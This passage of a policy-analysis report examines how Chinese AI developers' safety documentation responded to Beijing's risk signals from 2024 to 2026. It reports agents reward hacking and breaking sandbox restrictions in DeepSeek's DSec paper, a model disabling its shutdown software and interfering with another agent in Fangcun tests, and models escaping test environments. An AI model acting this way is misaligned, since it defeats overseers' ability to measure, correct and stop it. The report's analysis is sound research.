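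Xi then gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements by an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the speech's title as "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance". Xi used the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, in the speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI.

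Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response, much as the Politburo had in April 2025, and repeated China's support for open-source AI. A developer could take the speech as a reason to pay more attention to loss of control over AI, but not as a reason to stop publishing model weights.

### The warnings of September 2026

At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, listed five security challenges from AI. Wang said recent incidents at several large technology companies had shown the risk of advanced models losing control. According to Wang, some models had escaped their isolated environments during safety tests and gained access to real systems outside. TC260 described the same behaviour two weeks later in version 3.0 of its framework.

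Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics, and that this could lead to more violations of research ethics, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. The article does not report him mentioning weapons. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced the news under a broader headline about risks where AI meets biology. Wang also accused some countries of publishing misleading test reports on large models to discredit other countries' technology. A Chinese developer could easily conclude that an unflattering safety result would be used against it abroad.

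State Security Minister Chen Yixin followed on 13 September with an article in the internet regulator's magazine. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he warned first of a political threat from hostile forces using deepfakes and social media bots to spread rumours and divide society. He also wrote about AI that finds flaws in computer systems and creates software to exploit them, naming two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Because Chen was warning about foreign models used by China's adversaries, his article gives Chinese developers little reason to examine their own models.

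Chinese state media were hostile when American executives called for slower AI development that same month. *China Daily* called their appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. But on 15 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", ETV Bharat reports.

### How worried Beijing was, and about what

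CAICT, which runs the pledge, rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a 58-page report of 24 November 2025. The report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and loss of control ranked low because CAICT considered it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although Yu had warned about it four months earlier.

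CAICT was far more specific about cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. When testers made requests in plain language, as a non-expert would, they obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The results were a more practical warning to these three developers than any speech, because the tests covered their own products.

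Although loss of control ranked low, CAICT added it to its AI safety benchmark on 10 February 2026, in a new frontier safety category that also covers deception, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A risk can rank low because it seems distant and still be worth measuring. Even so, the November report gave developers no reason to think that the authorities expected results on loss of control soon.

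Analysts also disagree about what Xi meant in July 2026. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks *shikong* probably referred to AI systems going wrong, but doubts that China's leaders share many foreign safety researchers' worry about models pursuing their own goals. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech interpreted human control broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power.

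Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift. Leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of a speech, she writes, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place. She attributes this to better Chinese models and to China's wish to be a credible leader abroad, and leaves open whether action will follow. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* attributes the change in tone to the alarming hacking ability of the newest models.

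In both Lu's explanation and the one in Hürriyet Daily News, rising AI capability is a cause of the signals. It may also have caused any change in documentation.

### The strength of each signal

The table rates seniority as high for the party leadership and members of the Politburo Standing Committee; medium for ministries, regulators and central government documents; and low for think tanks and industry bodies. Specificity is high if the signal both describes a severe danger plainly and tells developers what to do about it, medium if it does only one, and low if it does neither.

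| Date | Signal | Seniority | Specificity | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | High | Low | Officials |
| December 2024 | Company pledge | Low | Medium | Developers |
| January 2025 | Ding at Davos | High | Low | Foreign leaders and business |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's launch paper | Low | Medium | Foreign governments and experts |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | High | Low | Officials |
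| July 2025 | Li at the World AI Conference | High | Low | Foreign and domestic |
| November 2025 | CAICT report and coding tests | Low | Medium, on cyberattack | Industry |
| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | Medium | Medium, on chemicals | Foreign governments |
| January 2026 | Xi at a Politburo session | High | Low | Officials |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | Medium | High, on loss of control | Developers |
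| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | High | Medium, on loss of control | Foreign and domestic |
| September 2026 | Wang's press conference | Medium | Medium, on loss of control | Domestic public |
| September 2026 | Chen's article | Medium | Medium, on cyberattack | Officials |

The ratings for the study sessions are the least certain, because outsiders see only summaries of what Xi says there.

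No signal rates high on both scales. Before 2026, the party's leaders did not publicly name a frontier risk that a developer could test for. Xi's July 2026 speech is the most senior signal on loss of control, but the agent policy had named that risk two months earlier and was clearer about what developers should do. If a developer began to write about loss of control in the summer of 2026, it would be hard to attribute the change to the speech rather than the policy. Biological weapons received the least attention. Yu's July 2025 warning about them was explicit, but he spoke as the head of a think tank.

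The pledge's effect is easier to test than that of the leaders' speeches, because only three of the four developers made the pledge. If it affected their documentation, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu should have written more about risks after December 2024, while Moonshot, which did not make the pledge, should have changed less. All four developers had access to the leaders' remarks, so the remarks alone cannot explain why one developer changed and another did not.

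## DeepSeek's documentation, from V3 to V4

DeepSeek signed the December 2024 company pledge in the same week that it released V3, its flagship at the time. That was too late for the pledge to affect V3's documentation, so any effect should have first appeared in 2025, in the documents for R1 and its successors.

### Safety as a training aim in V2, V3 and R1

DeepSeek wrote a little about safety before September 2024. In its V2 technical report of May 2024, it treated safety as one of several training aims. Its engineers added examples of safe answers to the training data and used a separate reward model to score the safety of the model's answers during training. All of this concerned how a chatbot should answer its users.

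The V3 report of December 2024 contains less about safety, which appears mainly as a category in RewardBench, a public test of how well a model judges which of two answers is better. A model does well in that category if, for example, it prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. DeepSeek used the result to show that V3 was a good judge of answers, which does not show that V3's own answers are safe.

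In the first R1 paper, from January 2025, DeepSeek described a final round of training to make the model more helpful and less harmful. It reported that after this training, R1 refused more questions in a Chinese test of factual knowledge, and its score fell. DeepSeek did not report how often R1 gave harmful answers.

These documents all score 1 on the disclosure scale in every risk area. DeepSeek wrote about harmful content, but did not discuss cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control as dangers of its models.

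### The peer-reviewed R1 paper

*Nature* published a revised R1 paper on 17 September 2025, two days after TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework. R1 was the first major language model to go through formal peer review, and users had downloaded it more than 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to CGTN (2025).

The revision added a safety report to the January version. In this appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that open release helps spread the technology but also creates a risk of misuse. It describes the filters around its own chatbot service and compares R1 with other leading models on six public safety benchmarks. It also tests R1 with its own questions, sorted by type of harm, checks the model's safety in different languages, and tries jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards.

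DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its filters. The filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so anyone who downloads the open-weight model gets it without them, and only the unfiltered results are relevant to misuse of that copy. For other companies' models, DeepSeek gave one result that combined the model and any filters around it, so R1's filtered results are the fair comparison with rivals.

These tests all check for harmful answers. DeepSeek did not set out to measure how much R1 could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, or whether R1 would resist human control. Publicly available safety benchmarks can include questions about weapons and hacking, but an overall score does not show how the model did on those questions. The revised paper therefore stays at level 1 in all three areas, although it contains far more safety testing than the January version.

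At least one researcher found even this testing inadequate. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* accompanies a published critique of the *Nature* paper. The critique lists limited safety evaluations among the paper's faults, along with contaminated training data and unresolved questions about who is accountable for what the model writes.

### Beijing or the referees

The paper is unlikely to be a response to version 2.0, despite its publication date. *Nature* received the manuscript in February 2025 and accepted it in July, about two months before TC260 published the new version. DeepSeek could have been responding to version 2.0 only if it had known of a draft.

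The referees' comments are a better explanation. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's team responded to them by describing the model in less humanlike terms and clarifying technical details, including the training data and the model's safety. One referee, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, said it becomes very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks if developers do not share much of this process publicly.

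Earlier signals are harder to rule out. Version 1.0 of the framework and the company pledge both came before the submission, and CAICT's March 2025 deadline for signatories to describe their test datasets fell while the paper was under review. DeepSeek also needed question banks on harmful content for its regulatory filing as the provider of a public chatbot. It may have had much of the test material before any referee asked about safety. If so, peer review would have led DeepSeek to publish results that it had partly because of Chinese rules.

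DeepSeek's later reports also suggest that the referees, rather than concern in Beijing, prompted the safety report. DeepSeek did not include one with its next flagships, although the signals from Beijing grew stronger over the following year. If those signals had prompted the first report, DeepSeek would have had even more reason to include another.

### V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek published the V3.2 report in December 2025, less than three months after the *Nature* paper. It is about reinforcement learning, training for agents and more efficient processing of long texts, and has no counterpart to the R1 safety report.

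DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in spring 2026. The contents list of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes sections on architecture, infrastructure, training and evaluation, but none on safety. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, then merged their abilities into one model. It names mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions as examples of their subjects, but not safety.

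DeepSeek described other tests in detail, so lack of space does not explain the omission. For office work, it designed 30 tasks from 13 industries and had people compare V4's answers with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing which model wrote which. For coding, it collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30. It also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers about using V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, as their main coding model. Its evaluations include no test of harmful answers, cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. The limitations it lists are a complicated architecture and training problems that it does not fully understand.

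In the V4 report, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models in the world by about three to six months on standard reasoning tests. A developer could argue from such a gap that releasing the weights adds little danger, because people can already use stronger models, but DeepSeek presents the gap only as a measure of competitiveness.

The table gives the disclosure levels for each document. They are provisional, since a sentence in an appendix could raise any of them.

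| Document | Date | Cyberattack | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 report | May 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V3 report | December 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R1 paper, first version | January 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R1 paper, peer-reviewed version | September 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V3.2 report | December 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V4 report | 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out a few sentences was enough to lower the score from 1 to 0 because, before the peer-reviewed paper, DeepSeek had reached level 1 with short passages about training. The drop does not show that DeepSeek stopped training its models to refuse harmful requests or stopped testing them for the regulator. But there is no sign here of the increase that the hypothesis predicts, and neither of the flagship reports that followed version 2.0 of the framework discussed loss of control.

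### The August 2026 update and an outside assessment

In August 2026 DeepSeek updated V4-Pro to V4 Pro 0813. On 26 November Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the payment did not depend on the outcome because the two sides had agreed on it in advance.

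Commissioning the assessment was a larger step than anything in DeepSeek's own reports, because a company that pays for an assessment it cannot edit risks bad publicity. But DeepSeek did not write the assessment, so it does not raise DeepSeek's disclosure levels. It also appeared more than three months after the update, too late to inform anyone deciding in August whether to use the model.

The assessment appeared after the official warnings of September 2026, but DeepSeek may have commissioned it before them, so the date does not show that the warnings prompted it. European rules could also have been a reason, because "systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.

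By November, DeepSeek had already begun to replace the model. In a launch post on 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in a new family, and said it was phasing out V4-Pro. From 14 September, it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a larger V4.1 model was ready. The assessment came out more than two months after DeepSeek was due to stop running V4-Pro on its own service.

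DeepSeek's launch post for V4.1-Flash came nine days after the internet regulator's press conference on models that escape their test environments. DeepSeek promoted the model on its benchmark results, speed, memory use and price. V4.1-Flash does not count as a flagship here because DeepSeek was planning a larger version, although DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro on benchmarks.

### Agents that exploit their reward

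DeepSeek's most revealing publication on AI behaviour is a paper about computing infrastructure, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It describes the system in which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can edit files and run commands. When it finishes, a program scores the result, for example by running tests on the code, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

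This method has a well-known weakness called reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding a copy of the answer. The score then looks like evidence of skill, and training reinforces the shortcut.

DeepSeek's agents searched system files and logs for leftover answers, tried to forge requests from the user and tried to replace a basic system program to get past checks. Some looked for existing solutions outside the sandbox by scanning the network for reachable services or downloading published code. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent tried to get around the restriction with an unusual file-system operation, which damaged the file system and forced it to shut down.

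Huang and colleagues distinguish these cases from ordinary accidents. One agent crashed its system while searching through every file on it. In a security exercise, another agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine but ran them in its own environment and crashed it. Neither agent had deliberately tried to damage the system.

DeepSeek's countermeasures limit which files and communication channels an agent can use and which network services it can reach for each task. DeepSeek acknowledges in the paper that these controls solve only part of the problem and offer no general defence against destructive behaviour.

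DeepSeek presents all this mainly as a training and infrastructure problem. Its stated concerns are that unearned scores make training and evaluation results unreliable, and that agents can disrupt other work on the same machines. The paper cites AI safety research when it introduces reward hacking, but does not discuss how the behaviour might affect people who use the finished models.

The evidence is also hard to interpret as a safety test. Huang and colleagues do not report how often agents behaved this way, or whether the controls made it rarer. Their experiments measure computing performance and leave the controls out. A single unit of the system runs about three million sandboxes a day, so even very rare behaviour would turn up regularly. *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (DIGITIMES, 29 September 2026) says that agents are "already learning"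 to exploit loopholes. Huang and colleagues show that agents tried to exploit them, but without rates they cannot show whether this became more common during training.

Even so, DeepSeek changed what it made public. The V4 report describes the same sandbox system in terms of varied tasks, fast loading, efficient use of memory and recovery from interruptions, and does not describe agents looking for answers. The later paper lists agents' untrustworthiness as one reason for the system's design.

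The paper appeared in the same month as version 3.0 of TC260's framework, which describes models that break out of test environments to improve their scores. The paper's cases closely resemble that description, but DeepSeek had used the system for every model from V3.2 in late 2025 to V4.1, so its engineers had probably collected the cases over many months. They also had a practical reason to write about them, because an agent that cheats in training wastes computing time and may not learn the intended skill.

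The paper gets no disclosure level because DeepSeek did not release it as documentation for a particular model. Even in a flagship model's technical report, it would not reach level 3 for loss of control, because DeepSeek does not present the behaviour as evidence about that risk.

### What outside testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested DeepSeek's models. Its first evaluation found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warns that security shortcomings and censorship may endanger app developers, consumers and US national security. CAISI has a national interest in the comparison, so its conclusions on cost and adoption should be treated with caution. Its security findings are different because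 the V4 report contains no security results to compare with outside findings.

CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months. Both figures may be reasonable, since DeepSeek was referring to standard reasoning tests and CAISI combined results from a suite of benchmarks. Neither figure measures danger, because a model can trail in general ability and still be useful to an attacker.

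The most detailed results on loss of control come from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations of an October 2026 update of V4.1-Flash, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When explicitly told to allow shutdown, it disabled the software in 2 per cent. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

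The updated model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. DeepSeek may therefore have improved its models' behaviour without describing the work in its flagship reports. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

Fangcun did all this through DeepSeek's public programming interface, with no funding or special access from the company. DeepSeek could have run similar tests before releasing V4 and included the results in its report. It may have run some that it never published.

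## Qwen's documentation, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.8

Alibaba had more warning of Beijing's concerns than DeepSeek did, because Alibaba Cloud helped draft TC260's February 2024 requirements. The Qwen team was publishing safety results for its flagship before TC260 released the first version of its framework.

### Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), published in July 2024, is the baseline. In a short section on safety and responsibility, it states that open weights speed up research and applications, and that safe models can limit the misuse of AI. The Qwen team collected prompts likely to get past a model's safeguards, tested models on them in several languages, and reported the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen2's largest model, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

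| Subject of the prompts | Qwen2-72B | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

Qwen2 did much better than Mixtral, but its lead over GPT-4 was less than one percentage point in every category. Yang and colleagues do not say how many prompts they used, so that lead could be due to chance. They acknowledge that Qwen2 still has much room for improvement, especially on pornography.

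All four subjects belong to content security. The prompts on illegal behaviour may have included some about hacking or weapons, but a single figure for the whole category does not show how Qwen2 answered them. Qwen2 therefore scores 1 on the disclosure scale in all three risk areas.

The Qwen team published its next flagship report, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), three months after version 1.0 of TC260's framework. The report has no counterpart to the Qwen2 safety test. Safety appears mainly in the rules for training Qwen's reward model. Under these rules, a good answer avoids content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour, and is free of bias about subjects such as gender, race, nationality and politics.

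The Qwen team does report safety scores for the reward model. It scored 92.71 on the safety part of RewardBench, the test that DeepSeek used for V3, while a rival model from Nvidia scored 95.10. The Qwen team warns that a higher-scoring reward model does not necessarily train a better model, so readers cannot use the 92.71 to estimate how safe Qwen2.5 is.

Qwen2.5 also scores 1 in every area, although its report, published after the first version of the framework, contains less evidence on safety than the one before it. The pledge is unlikely to have affected this report, because both date from December 2024.

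Qwen3 is a better test of the pledge. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's main public account of the model, appeared in May 2025, five months after Alibaba promised to inform the public about potential risks and a month after the Politburo's session on AI. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness, treats the Qwen3 report as the most relevant document on how Alibaba obtained its training data. How much the Qwen3 report discloses has not been determined, so it is unclear whether the pledge affected Alibaba's first flagship report after signing.

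### How Qwen3Guard works

Alibaba's most detailed work on safety, the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025), introduces a family of small filter models that flag unsafe text in users' prompts and chatbots' answers. Anyone may download the models, which come in three sizes and cover 119 languages and dialects.

One version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, classifies a whole prompt or answer as safe, controversial or unsafe. It also identifies the category of harm and, for an answer, whether the chatbot refused the request. The other version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks an answer as the chatbot generates it, so a service can stop harmful text before the user has read all of it.

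The "controversial" label is for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on a service's own policy. The Qwen team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked text as controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. A service can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

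This flexibility also makes the filter look better against its rivals. The largest Qwen3Guard-Gen model averages 90.0 on seven English tests of prompts, while the best rival averages 87.0. The scores combine how much unsafe text a filter catches with how often it raises false alarms. For each test, the Qwen team used whichever mode scored higher. In either mode alone, the published scores average about 86, slightly below the rival. Choosing a mode for each test is defensible if the tests use different standards for what counts as unsafe, but a company using the filter would have to know in advance which mode suits its users.

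### What the risk categories cover

Qwen3Guard sorts unsafe text into nine categories.

| Category | What it covers | Relation to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | Instructions for violence, including making, obtaining or using weapons; depictions of violence | Includes weapons, without separating biological or chemical ones |
| Non-violent illegal acts | Guidance on hacking, making drugs, stealing and similar acts | Includes hacking |
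| Sexual content | Sexual images, descriptions and references | None |
| Personal information | Unauthorised disclosure of names, addresses, medical records and similar data | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encouragement or detailed methods | None |
| Unethical acts | Discrimination, hate speech, insults, threats, extremism and similar content | None |
| Politically sensitive topics | Deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures | None |
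| Copyright violation | Unauthorised use of protected works | None |
| Jailbreak | Attempts to override a model's instructions, in prompts only | Indirect, since an attacker may use them to obtain dangerous help |

A request for help with a nerve agent would fall under violence, the same category as a description of a fight, and a request for attack code shares a category with advice on shoplifting. Even a very high score in either category would reveal little about the most dangerous requests. The Qwen team's example of how it wrote training prompts about violence concerns ordinary explosives. It gave a model keywords such as "bomb" and "TNT", and paired a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake so that the filter would not learn to treat the word "make" as dangerous.

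None of the filter's nine categories covers loss of control. The filter can also screen the reasoning that some models write before they answer, but only for the same kinds of harmful content. Model output containing a plan to disable the model's own shutdown software would fit no category unless the text was harmful in some other way.

The categories overlap considerably with TC260's list of 31 content risks. The political category is narrower than the Chinese rules, because it covers demonstrable falsehoods and its definition does not mention incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The Qwen team says it chose categories that reflect widely recognised social and ethical concerns, and it compares Qwen3Guard with filters from Meta, Google and Nvidia. The list therefore looks like an international content-moderation scheme with some allowance for Chinese concerns.

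Alibaba still had a practical use for Qwen3Guard under Chinese rules. A provider has to count harmful answers and refusals before filing a service with regulators, and Qwen3Guard can label both.

The report is unlikely to be a response to version 2.0 of TC260's framework, even though the two came out within weeks of each other. The main addition in version 2.0 concerned loss of control, which the filter does not cover. The Qwen team also had to assemble more than 1.19 million labelled examples and train the models, which probably took longer than a few weeks.

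### Whether a filter discloses a model's risks

Publishing a filter helps other companies make their services safer and lets them inspect and test it. But Qwen3Guard's main results measure how well it classifies text written by people and other models, not how often Alibaba's flagship model gives harmful answers or how much it could help an attacker.

As with DeepSeek's R1, anyone who downloads an open-weight Qwen model can also run it without the filter.

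In one experiment, the Qwen team did use the filter to change a model's behaviour, training a small model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, with rewards based on Qwen3Guard's classifications. The team explains on the model's card that the rewards also discouraged constant refusals, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise seem perfectly safe. It reports that the training made the model much safer while keeping it helpful. This shows that the method can work on a small model, but it is not evidence that Alibaba trained its flagships this way.

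For its training data, the Qwen team needed examples of unsafe answers, but models with safety training rarely produced them. It therefore used base models, which have not yet had that training, and names Qwen2.5-72B-Base as an example. Alibaba had already released that model's weights to the public. The team thus knew that people could obtain unsafe text more easily from one of its own open models than from the finished chatbot. It mentions this only to explain how it collected data, and gives no rate of harmful answers and no results for weapons or hacking.

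Qwen3Guard therefore does not raise any flagship's disclosure level. The same material in a flagship's report would have scored 1 in each area, because it treats hacking and weapons as kinds of prohibited content and does not assess them as dangers of a particular model.

### Launch posts in place of reports

Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each came with a technical report covering the whole generation. The main releases of 2026 seem to have come without one. On its official repository page, Qwen asks researchers to cite the launch posts for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, and refers readers to those posts and to the model cards for detailed results. The page covers skills, software and licences, but not safety.

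The Qwen team continued to write some technical reports. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) covers a variant of Qwen3.5 that also handles sound. A model card copied on the website of the AI company Interfaze refers readers to a technical report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the flagship's size. The team could therefore still write long reports, so it probably chose not to publish one for the flagship.

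If a developer publishes no technical report, a lack of safety results in its launch posts and model cards would be weaker evidence about its priorities than their omission from a long report like DeepSeek's for V4, which was an obvious place for safety tests. Posts and cards are shorter and mostly serve customers. Readers would know just as little about the risks in either case.

Alibaba has not always released the weights of its strongest models. Qwen says Qwen3.8 is the first model in its top "Max" class with public weights. Earlier Max models, including Qwen3-Max, were available only through Alibaba's services, so they had no downloadable files for a model card to accompany. A review of only the open models would therefore miss some of the flagships.

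| Flagship release | Date | Main documents | Cyberattack | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | July 2024 | Technical report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | December 2024 | Technical report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Technical report | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | Undetermined | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Launch post and model card | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |
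| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Launch post and model card | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |

The dates for Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are the dates of their reports. "Unscored" means that the level is undetermined, because a safety passage in any of a release's documents could set it. The only confirmed comparison, between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, shows no change of level. The January 2026 survey of popular model cards found few safety keywords in Qwen's cards, so a large increase in the cards' safety content before then is unlikely. The survey did not cover models released afterwards.

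### The release of Qwen3.8

Alibaba presented a preview of Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July 2026, two days after Xi warned in Shanghai about loss of control. The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Qwen's announcement, which promised open weights soon and ranked the model second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Alibaba formally launched the model on 3 August, giving developers API access, and published the weights on 12 August. Two days later it open-sourced a smaller Qwen3.8 model, and developers, research institutions and companies could download and use the series freely, according to 第一财经's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026).

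This was a staged release, since the service came before the weights, but that alone does not count as level 4. Qwen had promised on the first day of the preview to release the weights, so the wait looks like an ordinary product schedule. Competition is a plausible reason for the timing, because Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3 only days earlier. Publishing the weights also fit the support for open-source AI in Xi's speech.

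If Qwen's ranking was right, no open-weight model was stronger than Qwen3.8-Max, because Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models. Alibaba would have had little basis to argue that attackers could already download something better. That made a public assessment of misuse more important than it had been for Qwen2.5.

Alibaba also publicised behaviour relevant to loss of control. In *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*, 祝 (2026) reported for *Zhejiang Daily* that Qwen3.8 had worked for about 16 days without human intervention in a demonstration, building a framework for "self-evolving" agents from an empty folder. Officials had already warned about self-modifying AI and uncontrolled agents. Alibaba published the code and a full record of the work, so outsiders can check what the model did. But the demonstration, as reported, was about the model's skill and endurance,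 so it does not count as a test result for the risk, just as a cyber score in a table of achievements does not.

### Alibaba's company-level material

It is unclear whether Alibaba discusses frontier risk in its sustainability or corporate governance reports. A detailed discussion there would not change the levels above, which depend on what a developer publishes about a particular model. But it would show that Alibaba's management recognised the risk, so ignorance would be a less likely explanation for any omission from the model documents.

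Such reports would also be a poor way to date a reaction to Beijing, because companies usually publish them once a year. Beijing sent several signals between mid-2025 and mid-2026 alone, so if a new passage on AI risk appeared in the next annual report, readers could not tell from its date which signal had prompted it.

Alibaba could also warn the public in Qwen's usage policy, and a warning there could satisfy the December 2024 pledge. But neither the model cards nor the licence terms in the January 2026 survey referred to the policy, so someone who downloaded the weights could easily have missed it.

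## GLM's documentation, from GLM-4 to GLM-5.3

Zhipu's promise to publish information about severe AI risks predates both the Third Plenum and the first version of TC260's framework. In May 2024 it and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to set red lines and to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They could leave out details that would increase the danger or reveal sensitive commercial information.

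It is unclear whether Zhipu published such a framework. *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model card for its August 2026 flagship, mentions neither a framework nor a red line. Still, the promise gave Zhipu a reason to write about frontier risk, independent of what officials in Beijing said later.

### GLM-4 to GLM-5.2

Zhipu's main flagships between the Seoul summit and the summer of 2026 were GLM-4 (June 2024), GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-5 (February 2026) and GLM-5.2 (June 2026). The disclosure levels of the first three are undetermined, so it is unclear whether the December 2024 pledge, which Zhipu signed, affected disclosure for GLM-4.5.

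Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August without a technical report of its own. It still asks researchers who use the model to cite the GLM-5 technical report, which dates from February and so contains no tests of GLM-5.3. By the summer of 2026, Zhipu, like Alibaba, had moved to shorter documents for its flagship models.

More is known about GLM-5.2, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares Zhipu's claims with the results of American government tests. Zhipu released the model with open weights on 16 June and called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI notes that Zhipu reported no results for cyber capabilities, safeguards or agent security, which is how well an agent resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in, say, an email.

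CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. Zhipu itself had published no cyber results for the model.

In CAISI's tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in greater detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models did. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so this result shows only how willing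 the model was to help.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu may use on its service, but left the American companies' filters on. The comparison could therefore be unfair to Zhipu's own service, though it is fair to the downloaded model.

CAISI (2026) published the assessment on 17 July, four weeks before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3.

### The cyber scores on the GLM-5.3 card

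GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes every improvement to further training. The model card's two headline claims are that GLM-5.3 is the most capable open-weight model for coding and that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as Zhipu scaled up this training. The second claim appears under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability".

The card compares the two models on three cyber tests. The last column gives the scores it reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

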